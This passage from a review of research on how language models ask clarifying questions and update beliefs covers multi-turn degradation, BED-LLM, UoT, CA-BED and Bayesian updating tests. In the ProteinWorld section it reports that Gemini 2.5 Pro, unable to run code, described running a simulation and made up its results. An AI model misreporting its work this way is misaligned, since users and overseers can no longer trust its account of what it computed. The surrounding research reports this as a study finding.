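Answering too early seems to be a large part of the problem. In programming and mathematics, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. In the other four kinds of task, models usually answered at once. Nobody assigned models to answer early or late, so some of the difference may come from which tasks led models to answer early. But the length of the answers also suggests that early guesses do harm. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, apparently because models kept parts they had made up before they knew the facts.

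Models also used information from some turns more than others. In summaries written after eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, and only 8% were to documents from the second or third.

One experiment separates the effect of the earlier conversation from that of the missing facts. Laban and Hayashi added a final message that repeated every piece of information, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%. When GPT-4o got the same list with no conversation before it, it scored 91%. The last message contained everything it needed both times, so the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own premature answers, lowered its score by 14 points.

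### What newer models still get wrong

GPT-5, released in 2025, asked almost no redundant questions in Battleship, but newer models have improved less at handling information that arrives bit by bit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in pieces on five models. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. The researchers also reran conversations after replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by 0.22 in tasks that required software commands but lowered it by 0.13 in programming, where an early draft may be worth building on.

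Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a larger drop in 414 tasks of the same kind, with the average across eight models falling from 92% to 55%. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% in programming, but from 95% to 77% in mathematics and from 94% to 43% in database queries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88% in programming, from 95% to 65% in mathematics and from 94% to 42% in database queries.

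Chen and colleagues found that the average score fell by another eight points when the user considered an option and then rejected it, for example by considering two bags before staying with four. The new wrong answers often contained the rejected option. Even two harmless questions from the user about a requirement that stayed the same lowered the average score by four points, and Claude Sonnet 5's programming score fell from 88% to 58%. These errors are a problem for a model that asks questions, because its clarifying questions often name options that the user then rejects.

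In both of these 2026 studies, the user supplies all the facts without being asked, so the scores measure how well models use information, not how well they choose questions. Further training can largely correct the weakness, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used it to bring several of them back to between 92% and 100% of their score on complete instructions.

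### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

One possible remedy is to tell a model to reason step by step before it replies (chain-of-thought prompting). On QuestBench, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in planning from 8% to 34% but lowered its score on equations from 95% to 74%. GPT-4o's score rose from 87% to 92% on math word problems but fell from 24% to 16% in planning. The Battleship prompt also told the Captain to think step by step, but Llama and GPT-4o still asked those redundant questions.

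Models trained specifically to reason, such as GPT-5, are better at choosing questions. These models had the highest QuestBench scores in logic and planning. They also differ from the other models in size and the rest of their training, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning.

Reasoning models lost their advantage when the facts came in pieces. Laban and Hayashi tested two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which kept 64% and 61% of the scores they had earned with complete instructions. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, kept 62%. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

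The difference may come from how the tests present information. QuestBench puts all the known facts in one message, and the Battleship prompt shows the current board on every turn. When the facts are spread over a conversation, the model has to gather them from many messages, and reasoning may help less with that. GPT-5's performance as a Spotter in Battleship fits this explanation. Without writing code or being told to reason, it answered 97% of questions correctly when the board alone settled the answer, but 86% when the question was vague or depended on earlier turns, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" People scored 93% and 92% on the same two kinds of question.

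## How can a model compute the best question during a conversation?

The calculations in Battleship and Guess Who? relied on a program that could list or generate the possible targets. When the target is a celebrity or a taste in films, a language model can suggest the possibilities itself. Choudhury and colleagues presented a method that uses this ability, BED-LLM, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The language model supplies the possible targets, the candidate questions and the probabilities of the answers, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The method needs no further training, so developers can add it to an existing model.

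### One turn of BED-LLM

Suppose the target is a celebrity, and the questioner has learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. BED-LLM begins each turn by listing people who fit the answers so far.

The simplest way to get such a list is in-context updating, which here means putting the history in the prompt and asking for a name repeatedly. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026), a talk on the method, shows that this can produce too little variety. Given a history in which the person was known for contributions to the arts but not to science, the model gave 200 names independently. Of these, 93 were Vincent van Gogh, 44 were Salvador Dalí and 37 were Frida Kahlo, and only three other people made up the rest. This distribution has an entropy of about two bits, the same as a uniform choice among four names. Models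 also suggest people whom the history rules out. Given a history in which the person was male and often associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its fifteen suggestions.

To reduce the repetition, BED-LLM asks the model for a varied list of names in a single reply. For each name, the model estimates how probable each earlier answer would be if that were the person, and the program removes the name if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. Names from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest answer. If the list has fewer than 15 names, the program repeats the process up to three times. It then gives every remaining name the same probability, deliberately ignoring the model's own estimates of which names are likelier.

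The program next gives the model the history and the list, and the model proposes 15 questions that would divide the list into roughly equal parts. The model then predicts the answer to each question for each name, assuming that name is the right one, so a list of 15 names requires 225 predictions. The program uses these predictions to estimate each question's expected information gain, asks the one with the highest estimate, adds the answer to the history and starts again. If only one name is left, it asks whether that is the person.

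### The calculation for one question

Let θ₁ to θ_N be the names on the list, and let p(y | θₙ, x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y if θₙ is the target. Averaging over the names gives the overall probability of each answer:

p̂(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | θₙ, x)

The estimate of the expected information gain is then

EIG(x) ≈ H(p̂(y | x)) − (1/N) Σ H(p(y | θₙ, x))

This is the earlier formula that starts from the answer, with a short list of names in place of all possible targets.

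For the question "Is this person European?", Choudhury and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.97 bits for the first term, the predictive entropy, and 0.17 bits for the second, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. These values would arise if 40% of the people on the list were European and the model were 97.5% sure of the right answer for each person. The overall probability of a "yes" would then be 0.4 × 0.975 + 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.405, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. For any one person, the two answers would have probabilities of 97.5% and 2.5%, which give an entropy of 0.17 bits.

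Two of the other candidate questions would provide almost no information. Everyone on the list would answer "no" to "Was this person born in Antarctica?", and the conversation history already settles whether the person was born in the 19th century. Both terms are close to zero for these questions, so the calculation filters out redundant questions like those that Llama 4 Scout kept asking in Battleship. In Rainforth's version of the game, the questioner asks whether the person is European and hears "no". That answer would remove David Beckham and Rafael Nadal from the list but leave Barack Obama and Elvis Presley.

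Fifteen names are a tiny sample of all celebrities, but they can be enough because the program only has to rank the questions correctly. Choudhury and colleagues checked this at one point in a game whose target was the actress Saoirse Ronan. A list of ten names produced the same ranking of five candidate questions as a list of 85.

### Measuring uncertainty over the answer

In a consistent probability model, it makes no difference whether the calculation of information gain starts from the target or from the answer. With a language model it does, because the model implies different joint probabilities depending on which of the two it generates first. In general,

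p(θ) · p(y | θ, x) ≠ p(y | x) · p(θ | x, y)

Suppose a model asked for an artist names van Gogh 45% of the time and gives a probability of 1 to van Gogh being European. The joint probability of "van Gogh" and "European" is then 0.45. If the same model is first asked whether the unknown artist is European, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and then name van Gogh 90% of the time, which makes the joint probability 0.54. Bayes' rule requires the two joint probabilities to be equal, so whoever designs the method must decide which order to trust.

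The choice of order depends mainly on which quantity the model can give sensible probabilities. The quantity that comes first only has to be sampled, which language models do well even when the samples are long and complicated. The one that comes second needs a probability for every possible value, because the program must calculate its entropy. This is easy for a short answer such as "yes", "no" or "maybe". But a target may be a whole paragraph about somebody's taste in films, and the probability of a paragraph depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so its entropy would partly measure how many ways there are to phrase the same taste.

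BED-LLM therefore generates the target first and measures uncertainty about the answer. The aim is still to reduce uncertainty about the target, but the model never has to estimate that uncertainty directly.

Another drawback of the reverse order, in which the model generates the answer first, is that its implied belief about the celebrity can differ depending on whether it is considering a question about Europe or one about music. The questioner's current belief should not depend on a question it has not asked yet.

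Choudhury and colleagues would still prefer the reverse order when the target is simple and the answers are free text, such as when a questioner needs to choose between two diagnoses and lets patients describe their pain in their own words. Sometimes the designer can also choose a better target. If a user wants a computer program, many different pieces of code do the same job, so uncertainty about what the program should output is more meaningful than uncertainty about the code.

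When the model predicts the answer for one candidate, BED-LLM shows it only the candidate and the question, without the earlier turns. Over five models and three sets of targets, the average success rate was 69% with this method and 64% with the earlier turns included. Leaving them out is reasonable if the target determines the answers, as an animal mostly does. It would fail for the staircase lamp if the candidates were only "on" and "off", because the likely position of one switch would then depend on what the questioner had heard about the other.

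### What each part contributes

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions with their three sets of 100 targets. The "things" ranged from clothing and plants to mythical creatures. They used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. They reported an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. In the main results, where the same model asks and answers, the average gain across the 18 combinations of model and target set is about 40 points.

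The table gives the success rate after 20 questions for one combination and the average over all 18. The last four rows are versions of BED-LLM with one part changed.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 30% |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62% | 40% |
| Most even split of the list | 83% | 55% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 71% |
| With predictive entropy instead of information gain | 88% | 58% |
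| With uncertainty measured over the target | 70% | 42% |
| With raw in-context beliefs | 25% | 27% |
| With the model picking the question | 70% | 39% |

The quality of the list matters most. When the method used raw in-context beliefs, which are not filtered to remove names that contradict the history, it did slightly worse on average than plain prompting, even though it still calculated the information gain of every question. With a properly filtered list, choosing the question that splits it most evenly was enough to reach 55%.

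The even-split method assumes that each target has one definite answer to each question. BED-LLM gains a further 16 points, mainly because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the questioner knew the target. Predictive entropy uses the model's graded answer probabilities without this subtraction, and it raised the average only about two points above the even split.

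In the last row, the model saw the same candidate questions and had to choose the most informative one by reasoning. Its choices were much worse than the program's. The models could propose good questions and predict their answers, but they couldn't reliably combine those predictions without the program's arithmetic.

Each result for a single combination comes from 100 games, with a standard error of up to five points, so small differences between individual models mean little. BED-LLM also kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers. In games of up to 50 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout, although the other methods partly caught up as they solved the easier targets.

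All six models date from 2024, and later results are less favourable. Kriz and colleagues tested a small model from 2026 and found only modest gains over prompting. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) suggest in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that reasoning models may no longer need these methods.

### Learning what films somebody likes

A person's taste in films has no standard name, and two people with similar tastes may answer the same question differently. To test BED-LLM on such a target, Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 turn the film ratings of each of 200 real people into a paragraph describing that person's taste. A language model then played the role of each person.

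The questioner's candidates were paragraphs too. One in Rainforth's talk describes somebody who loves fast thrillers with clever plot twists and dislikes subtitles. At each turn, the method aimed for at least five such paragraphs and compared eight multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options plus "none of the above". The multiple-choice format kept answers short enough for the model to give every option a probability.

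After each of five questions, the questioner recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated each from 1 to 5 by how well it matched the hidden paragraph. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from plain prompting or from choosing questions by predictive entropy. But plain prompting came closer to BED-LLM than it had in 20 Questions, and BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different models.

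Predictive entropy did no better than plain prompting. It counts all uncertainty about the answer as useful, which is less of a problem in 20 Questions, where most sensible questions have a fairly definite answer.

A model judged the films using a written profile, so a high rating means that the films suited that profile. Nobody asked the original 200 people whether they would want to watch the films.

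### Simulating a tree of answers

BED-LLM is greedy, so a problem like the staircase lamp can mislead it. An older method, *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (UoT; Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), looks several questions ahead. It starts with a list of possible targets and has the model propose several questions. For each question, the model sorts the targets by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for each group and sorts again, up to three questions deep. The method builds this tree of possible conversations before it asks the user anything.

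Every question in the tree gets a reward for splitting its group evenly:

R = H / (1 + |p_yes − p_no| / λ)

Here H is the entropy of the answer, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for uneven splits. An even split scores 1. A split of 75% to 25% has an entropy of 0.81 bits and, if λ is 1, scores 0.81 / 1.5 = 0.54. The program adds up the rewards along each branch, weights the branches by the probabilities of the answers, and averages over the follow-up questions. It then asks the opening question with the highest total.

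Suppose two questions, one about feathers and one about Africa, each split eight animals evenly. A greedy questioner would score them equally. If the model can generate good follow-up questions for the feathered animals but none for the African ones, the question about feathers gets a higher total in the tree.

Hu and colleagues tested five models on 20 Questions, simplified medical diagnosis, and troubleshooting of computers and equipment. They report a relative improvement of 38.1% over plain prompting. The success rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points when the model received the list of possible targets, and by about 10 when it had to generate the list itself. The table shows GPT-4's results.

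| Task | Prompting, no list | UoT, no list | Prompting, with list | UoT, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 111 common items | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| 20 Questions, larger set of things | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

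In the first diagnosis task, giving GPT-4 a list of the five possible diseases raised its success rate by 47 points without any planning, and adding UoT's planning raised it by six more. In troubleshooting, the list alone raised the success rate by only five points, but it made the planning far more useful, presumably because the tree needs a good set of targets to sort.

It is less clear that looking ahead helped. Hu and colleagues found that UoT performed strongly when it simulated only one step and improved gradually with more steps, but they stopped at three because of the cost. Theory also gives some reason to expect only modest gains from looking ahead. *BALAR* (2026), a paper on a related method, proves that the 63% guarantee also covers a greedy questioner that adapts to the answers, under the same independence assumption, but only relative to the best fixed set of questions.

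### Keeping a candidate after a doubtful answer

UoT removes every target that doesn't fit an answer. Hu and colleagues point out that this is often wrong outside guessing games, because a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), which builds on UoT and BED-LLM, lowers the probability of a target that doesn't fit instead of removing it.

The model estimates the likelihood of each possible answer for every target. Arnould and colleagues then replace each likelihood P with 0.7P + 0.3, in case the user or the model is mistaken. An answer that the model considers impossible for a target therefore multiplies that target's weight by 0.3 instead of 0, while an answer it considers certain leaves the weight unchanged. The adjusted likelihoods no longer add up to one across the answers, but Bayes' rule depends only on the ratios between targets.

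Suppose the target is a hippopotamus and the only other candidate is an otter. A user who thinks of hippos as land animals answers "no" to "Does it spend much of its time in water?". Strict elimination would remove both animals. If the user instead mistakenly answers "yes" to "Is it a good climber?", and the model wrongly treats that answer as certain for otters and impossible for hippos, the hippo's probability falls from 50% to 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%. One clear answer in the hippo's favour, for example about its weight, brings it back to 50%, and a second raises it to 77%.

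CA-BED chooses questions with a tree like UoT's, but it scores the end of each branch by the total fall in entropy since the start of the conversation. When several follow-ups are possible, it uses the value of the best one, because the questioner would never ask a worse one. Hu and colleagues had tried this with UoT, and GPT-4 solved 64% of the common items, compared with 71% when they averaged the values instead. One possible reason is that the highest of several rough estimates is often too high.

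The conversation stops when one target reaches a probability of 80% or the questions run out. Arnould and colleagues tested the method on the same 111 common items and on 100 murder mysteries, in which the questioner interrogates five suspects. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions.

| Method | Murder mysteries | 20 Questions | Questions per game of 20 Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
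| UoT | 29.0% | 60.4% | 7.2 |
| UoT with softened elimination | 33.0% | 90.1% | 12.8 |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 82.9% | 12.8 |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0% | 89.2% | 8.8 |

Plain prompting solved 27.6% of the mysteries and 57.7% of the games of 20 Questions. The second row shows UoT with its likelihoods softened in the same way as CA-BED's and the same 80% threshold. In 20 Questions, this version did at least as well as CA-BED, so most of the improvement there came from not ruling out targets after one answer. CA-BED's more detailed likelihoods seem to matter in the mysteries, where a piece of evidence can point weakly towards several suspects.

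Multiple-choice questions gave more information per turn in 20 Questions but made results worse in the mysteries. In the mysteries, the model often wrote options that overlapped, so the answers didn't match its likelihoods.

Every planning method in this comparison looked two questions ahead. The results therefore support graded beliefs but can't show how much the lookahead contributed.

CA-BED also helped models other than DeepSeek's. In 20 Questions, it raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 nano, a small 2026 model, from 29% to 82%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61% to 83%. The three models' success rates differed widely under plain prompting but were within one percentage point of one another with CA-BED.

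Arnould and colleagues then gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it to identify the target. For the murder mysteries, it found the culprit in 95% of the plainly prompted conversations, compared with 28% for the original questioner, but in only 43% of CA-BED's conversations. Arnould and colleagues suggest that plain prompting produces more direct guesses, which make the solution obvious once the answerer confirms one. But if the solution was that obvious, the original questioner should have found it too. Its main weakness seems to have been using the answers, as Llama's was in Battleship, and for these mysteries interpreting the answers better would have helped more than asking better questions.

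### The cost of calculating

Users have to wait while BED-LLM chooses a question. For 100 games about animals with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took two and a half hours, while plain prompting took 26 minutes. The variant that measures uncertainty over the target took more than 41 hours because it calculates probabilities for whole descriptions of targets instead of short answers. Choosing by full information gain took no longer than choosing by predictive entropy, since both use the same predictions.

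Reusing earlier work can save some of this time. BED-LLM keeps the candidates that survive each answer. CA-BED stores its likelihoods and can reuse them anywhere in the tree because they depend only on the question and the target. Even so, with three yes-or-no questions at each point, the tree grows from 36 paths for two steps to 216 for three. Pruning the tree roughly halved the amount of text UoT used, but GPT-4's success on the common items fell from 71% to 62%.

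These methods leave the model unchanged and repeat the calculation at every turn, as *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) points out. A model trained to ask good questions avoids the repeated calculation. In Kriz and colleagues' tests, BED-LLM took 61 times as long per game as such a model.

The methods also need usable probabilities. BED-LLM takes them from the model's next-word predictions where it can. Arnould and colleagues found that many recent models either don't expose these probabilities or put almost all the probability on one answer, so CA-BED prompts the model to write out the likelihoods instead. Neither approach guarantees accurate probabilities.

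### Targets the model doesn't think of

BED-LLM's success rate, averaged over the six models, was 86% for animals, 74% for celebrities and 52% for things. A model can list animals by working through the main groups, but "things" has no such clear divisions. The scoring, which accepted only the exact name or one of a few listed alternatives, may also explain part of the difference.

If the true target is missing from the list, the program still finds a question with a high expected gain, but that question distinguishes between the wrong candidates and may not help identify the right one. A questioner with a fixed list would give the missing target a prior of zero for the whole game. BED-LLM generates new candidates during the game, so a target that was missing at first can appear later, when the answers have narrowed the field.

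A factual mistake is harder to undo. Suppose the target is a platypus and the user correctly says that it lays eggs, but the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.1 for a platypus. Because this is below the threshold of 0.2, the program will remove the platypus every time the model suggests it. CA-BED's softened likelihoods would keep the platypus as a candidate, but Arnould and colleagues tested CA-BED only with complete lists of targets.

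*BALAR* reduces the problem by describing a target through several features. With five features and four possible values for each, the model has to propose only 20 values, but the belief covers 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The method can therefore arrive at a combination that the model would never have proposed as a whole, as long as the model has proposed each value in it. It initially assumes that the features are independent, which gives some unlikely combinations too much probability.

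## Does a model draw the right conclusions from the answers?

A good question is useful only if the model interprets the answer correctly. In Battleship, Llama 4 Scout's main weakness was using the answers it received. Misreading an answer also makes later questions worse, because the model bases them on a wrong conclusion.

In the dinner example, learning that it is a birthday should lower the probability of "quiet" from 0.70 to 0.44. A model that ignores the answer stays at 0.70 and books a quiet place, although a lively one is now more likely to be right. A model that leaves out the prior and uses only the birthday rates, 20% for quiet dinners and 60% for lively ones, drops too far, to 0.25. When the user mentions the grandfather, the correct probability rises to 0.80, but the model without the prior reaches only 0.63.

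Bayes' rule has two consequences that researchers can test even when they don't know the right probabilities. First, the order of the answers makes no difference. Hearing about the grandfather before the birthday also leads to 0.80. Second, the probabilities that could follow a question, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the current probability. The birthday question has a 0.32 chance of lowering the probability of "quiet" to 0.44 and a 0.68 chance of raising it to 0.82. The average is 0.70, the starting probability.

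### Early tests of in-context updating

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested and rejected the idea, suggested by many researchers, that a language model approximates Bayes' rule when it learns from examples in its prompt. They explain their test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that the next patient's headache will go away. If the model first invents results for some of the remaining patients, its predictions should still average 60% over many repetitions, because invented results provide no information about the drug. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

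In three experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in certain settings. Their predictions held steady over short sequences of data they generated themselves but drifted over longer ones, as if the models were learning from that data. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models also weight evidence by its position in the prompt, so the order of the answers can change the conclusion.

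*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on automated scientific research, gives an example of a model that fails to take its prior into account. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 statements that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its probability fell to 0.51. A program that combined the prior with the model's reading of the evidence produced 0.74.

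These models are old, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. Newer studies still find errors, but in different directions. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models discarded most of their prior belief after the first results and updated more accurately after that. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, the beliefs researchers read from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity changed by about the right amount early on but by too little later. A single correction, such as telling models to give new evidence less weight, would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others.

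### Consistent beliefs can still be wrong

A model can err by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from its own prior and likelihoods, or by starting from a prior or likelihoods that are wrong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) documents the first kind of error. The researchers asked two models for their priors, likelihoods and posteriors, and both consistently stated lower posteriors than their priors and likelihoods implied. The errors were small compared with the spread of people's errors on the same task.

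Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examined whether correcting this kind of inconsistency makes a model more useful. They obtained a model's priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them to get the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and measured how far the model's actual belief was from it, a distance they call the information processing gap. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led the model to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world incorrectly, so exact calculation carries the error into the posterior.

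Suppose a printer is equally likely to have a power fault or a software fault, and the user reports that its light is off and its screen is blank. Each of these facts alone favours a power fault by four to one. A program that treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get sixteen to one, or a 94% probability of a power fault. But if a printer with its light off almost always has a blank screen, the second fact adds little, and the right probability is close to 80%. A model that reads both replies together might allow for this without any arithmetic.

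Rules of thumb are not always better, though. BED-LLM did far worse with raw in-context beliefs than with a list filtered for contradictions.

### Testing beliefs with bets

Filbry, Melo and Gal tested how well newer models can update their beliefs without an outside program. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of two things will happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bookmaker could sell the model a ticket on each at those prices, with the winning ticket paying 1. The model would pay 1.10 and get back 1, whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever somebody's probabilities break the basic rules.

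Filbry and colleagues tested three rules of probability, using ten sets of questions about future events for each. The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to one, a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when asked about a death toll reaching "four figures".

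When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered related questions in the same conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of the 30 sets. The test counts every inconsistency, however small, so it doesn't show how wrong the probabilities were.

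A questioner usually keeps the whole history in one conversation, which should help. BED-LLM gets each likelihood from a separate prompt. Its program makes the final probabilities add up to one, but it can't correct a likelihood that changes with the wording of the question.

### Two tests of belief updating

Filbry and colleagues then tested sequences of updates in two settings. One was 20 Questions with 40 animals from BED-LLM's list of 100. The model judged how well each candidate animal fitted the whole history, and the researchers compared these judgements with a calculation from the model's own likelihoods for the individual answers. This comparison tests only consistency, so a model that wrongly treated platypuses as animals that don't lay eggs could still pass.

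The other setting, ProteinWorld, has an exact right answer. The task is to identify a protein through experiments. Each world has eight proteins, eight attributes and six experiments, all invented so that the model can't rely on memory. The prompt gives the prior and every probability distribution, and the model must state the posterior. A program then uses the model's stated belief to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, so poor choices of experiment come from poor beliefs.

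In one small example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment measures an attribute as −1.47. The attribute's values follow a bell curve for each protein, and the likelihood is the height of that curve at −1.47. It is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B ranked the proteins correctly, but its probabilities were much too close together, at 64.3% for Xylocorein and 35.7% for Nebulase.

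To measure the size of such errors, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

where p is the correct probability of each target and q is the model's. It is zero when the two beliefs agree, and here it comes to 0.46 bits. The measure is especially severe when a model almost rules out a target that is still plausible, a mistake that later answers may be unable to correct.

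Without reasoning, all five models tested soon moved far from the correct beliefs in both settings. By the end, they gave the true target a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal questioner did, which used exact beliefs to choose its own questions or experiments. The weaker models did little better than chance in ProteinWorld.

### What reasoning and code add

Three of the five models could also reason at length before answering, and this greatly improved their updates. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B got the Xylocorein example exactly right and matched the ideal questioner throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld. In 20 Questions, its beliefs remained mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model reached its length limit before finishing. The models also often wasted thousands of words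 rechecking a correct result.

Reasoning was not enough in a harder version, where attributes affect one another and most experiments give noisy results. No simple formula gives the likelihoods, so the usual approach is to simulate many random cases and average the results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs in one example after two experiments.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
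|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

When Gemini could only reason, it recognised that it needed a simulation, described running one, and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins, even though there was a 42% chance that one of them was right. When it could run Python code, it wrote a correct program that simulated a million cases for each protein. Across all the hard worlds, Gemini with code matched the ideal questioner.

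Not every reasoning model makes up simulations. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and made a rough calculation instead.

### Does BED-LLM still help a reasoning model?

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models still benefit from BED-LLM. They rebuilt the method and ran it on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Gemma 4 model and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B. For comparison, they prompted the same models to carry out the procedure in their own reasoning by listing up to ten possible animals, proposing up to ten questions, calculating each question's expected information gain and asking the best one.

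BED-LLM had no consistent advantage over the prompted models, which matched its success rate over the course of the game and sometimes exceeded it. Filbry and colleagues cautiously conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need the outside program. They plotted the success rates but gave no figures for the difference. If each method played one game per animal, its success rate would have a standard error of up to eight percentage points, so the comparison could miss a moderate advantage for either method.

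The comparison also covers only three open models and one game, and animals were the easiest of BED-LLM's three sets of targets. Models might find it harder to keep a good list of candidates in their reasoning when the target could be any object or a person's taste in films. The result doesn't show that information gain is unnecessary, because the prompt told the models to calculate it.

### Learning from an ideal assistant

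Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then finds out which one the user wanted. The assistant never asks about preferences, so the task tests only how well it learns from the user's choices.

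Most models learned little. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 37% of the time after both the first and fifth rounds, while random guessing would give 33%. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and human participants improved from 39% to 47%. A program that used Bayes' rule to track all 624 possible sets of preferences improved from 58% to 81%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a blog post about the work, explains that untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

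The researchers trained three small models in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the user's choice. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it learned to imitate the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows how often Gemma then chose correctly. The hotel and shopping results are from the final round, and Gemma had no training on either task.

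| Training | Flights, first round | Flights, fifth round | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian teaching | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The program makes mistakes, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. After one round, nobody could infer the user's exact preferences from the evidence. The program's guesses show what a good assistant should conclude from that evidence, whereas the correct answers depend partly on facts the assistant doesn't have yet.

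The skill transferred well to hotels, where the task has the same structure as flights. It also helped with web shopping, where the product descriptions were real and the preferences were too varied for the researchers to write an exact Bayesian program. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, though Bayesian teaching was only three points better than training on correct answers for Qwen in web shopping.

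The researchers also tested the models on the flight choices of 500 people. Untrained models started well because people's preferences are fairly predictable, but didn't improve over the rounds. The trained models did improve, and those trained with Bayesian teaching did better than the exact program. The program assumed that people always choose according to fixed preferences, but the participants' choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. As in the work of Chen, Jörke and colleagues, exact calculation lost its advantage when its assumptions were wrong.

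### What the trained models learned

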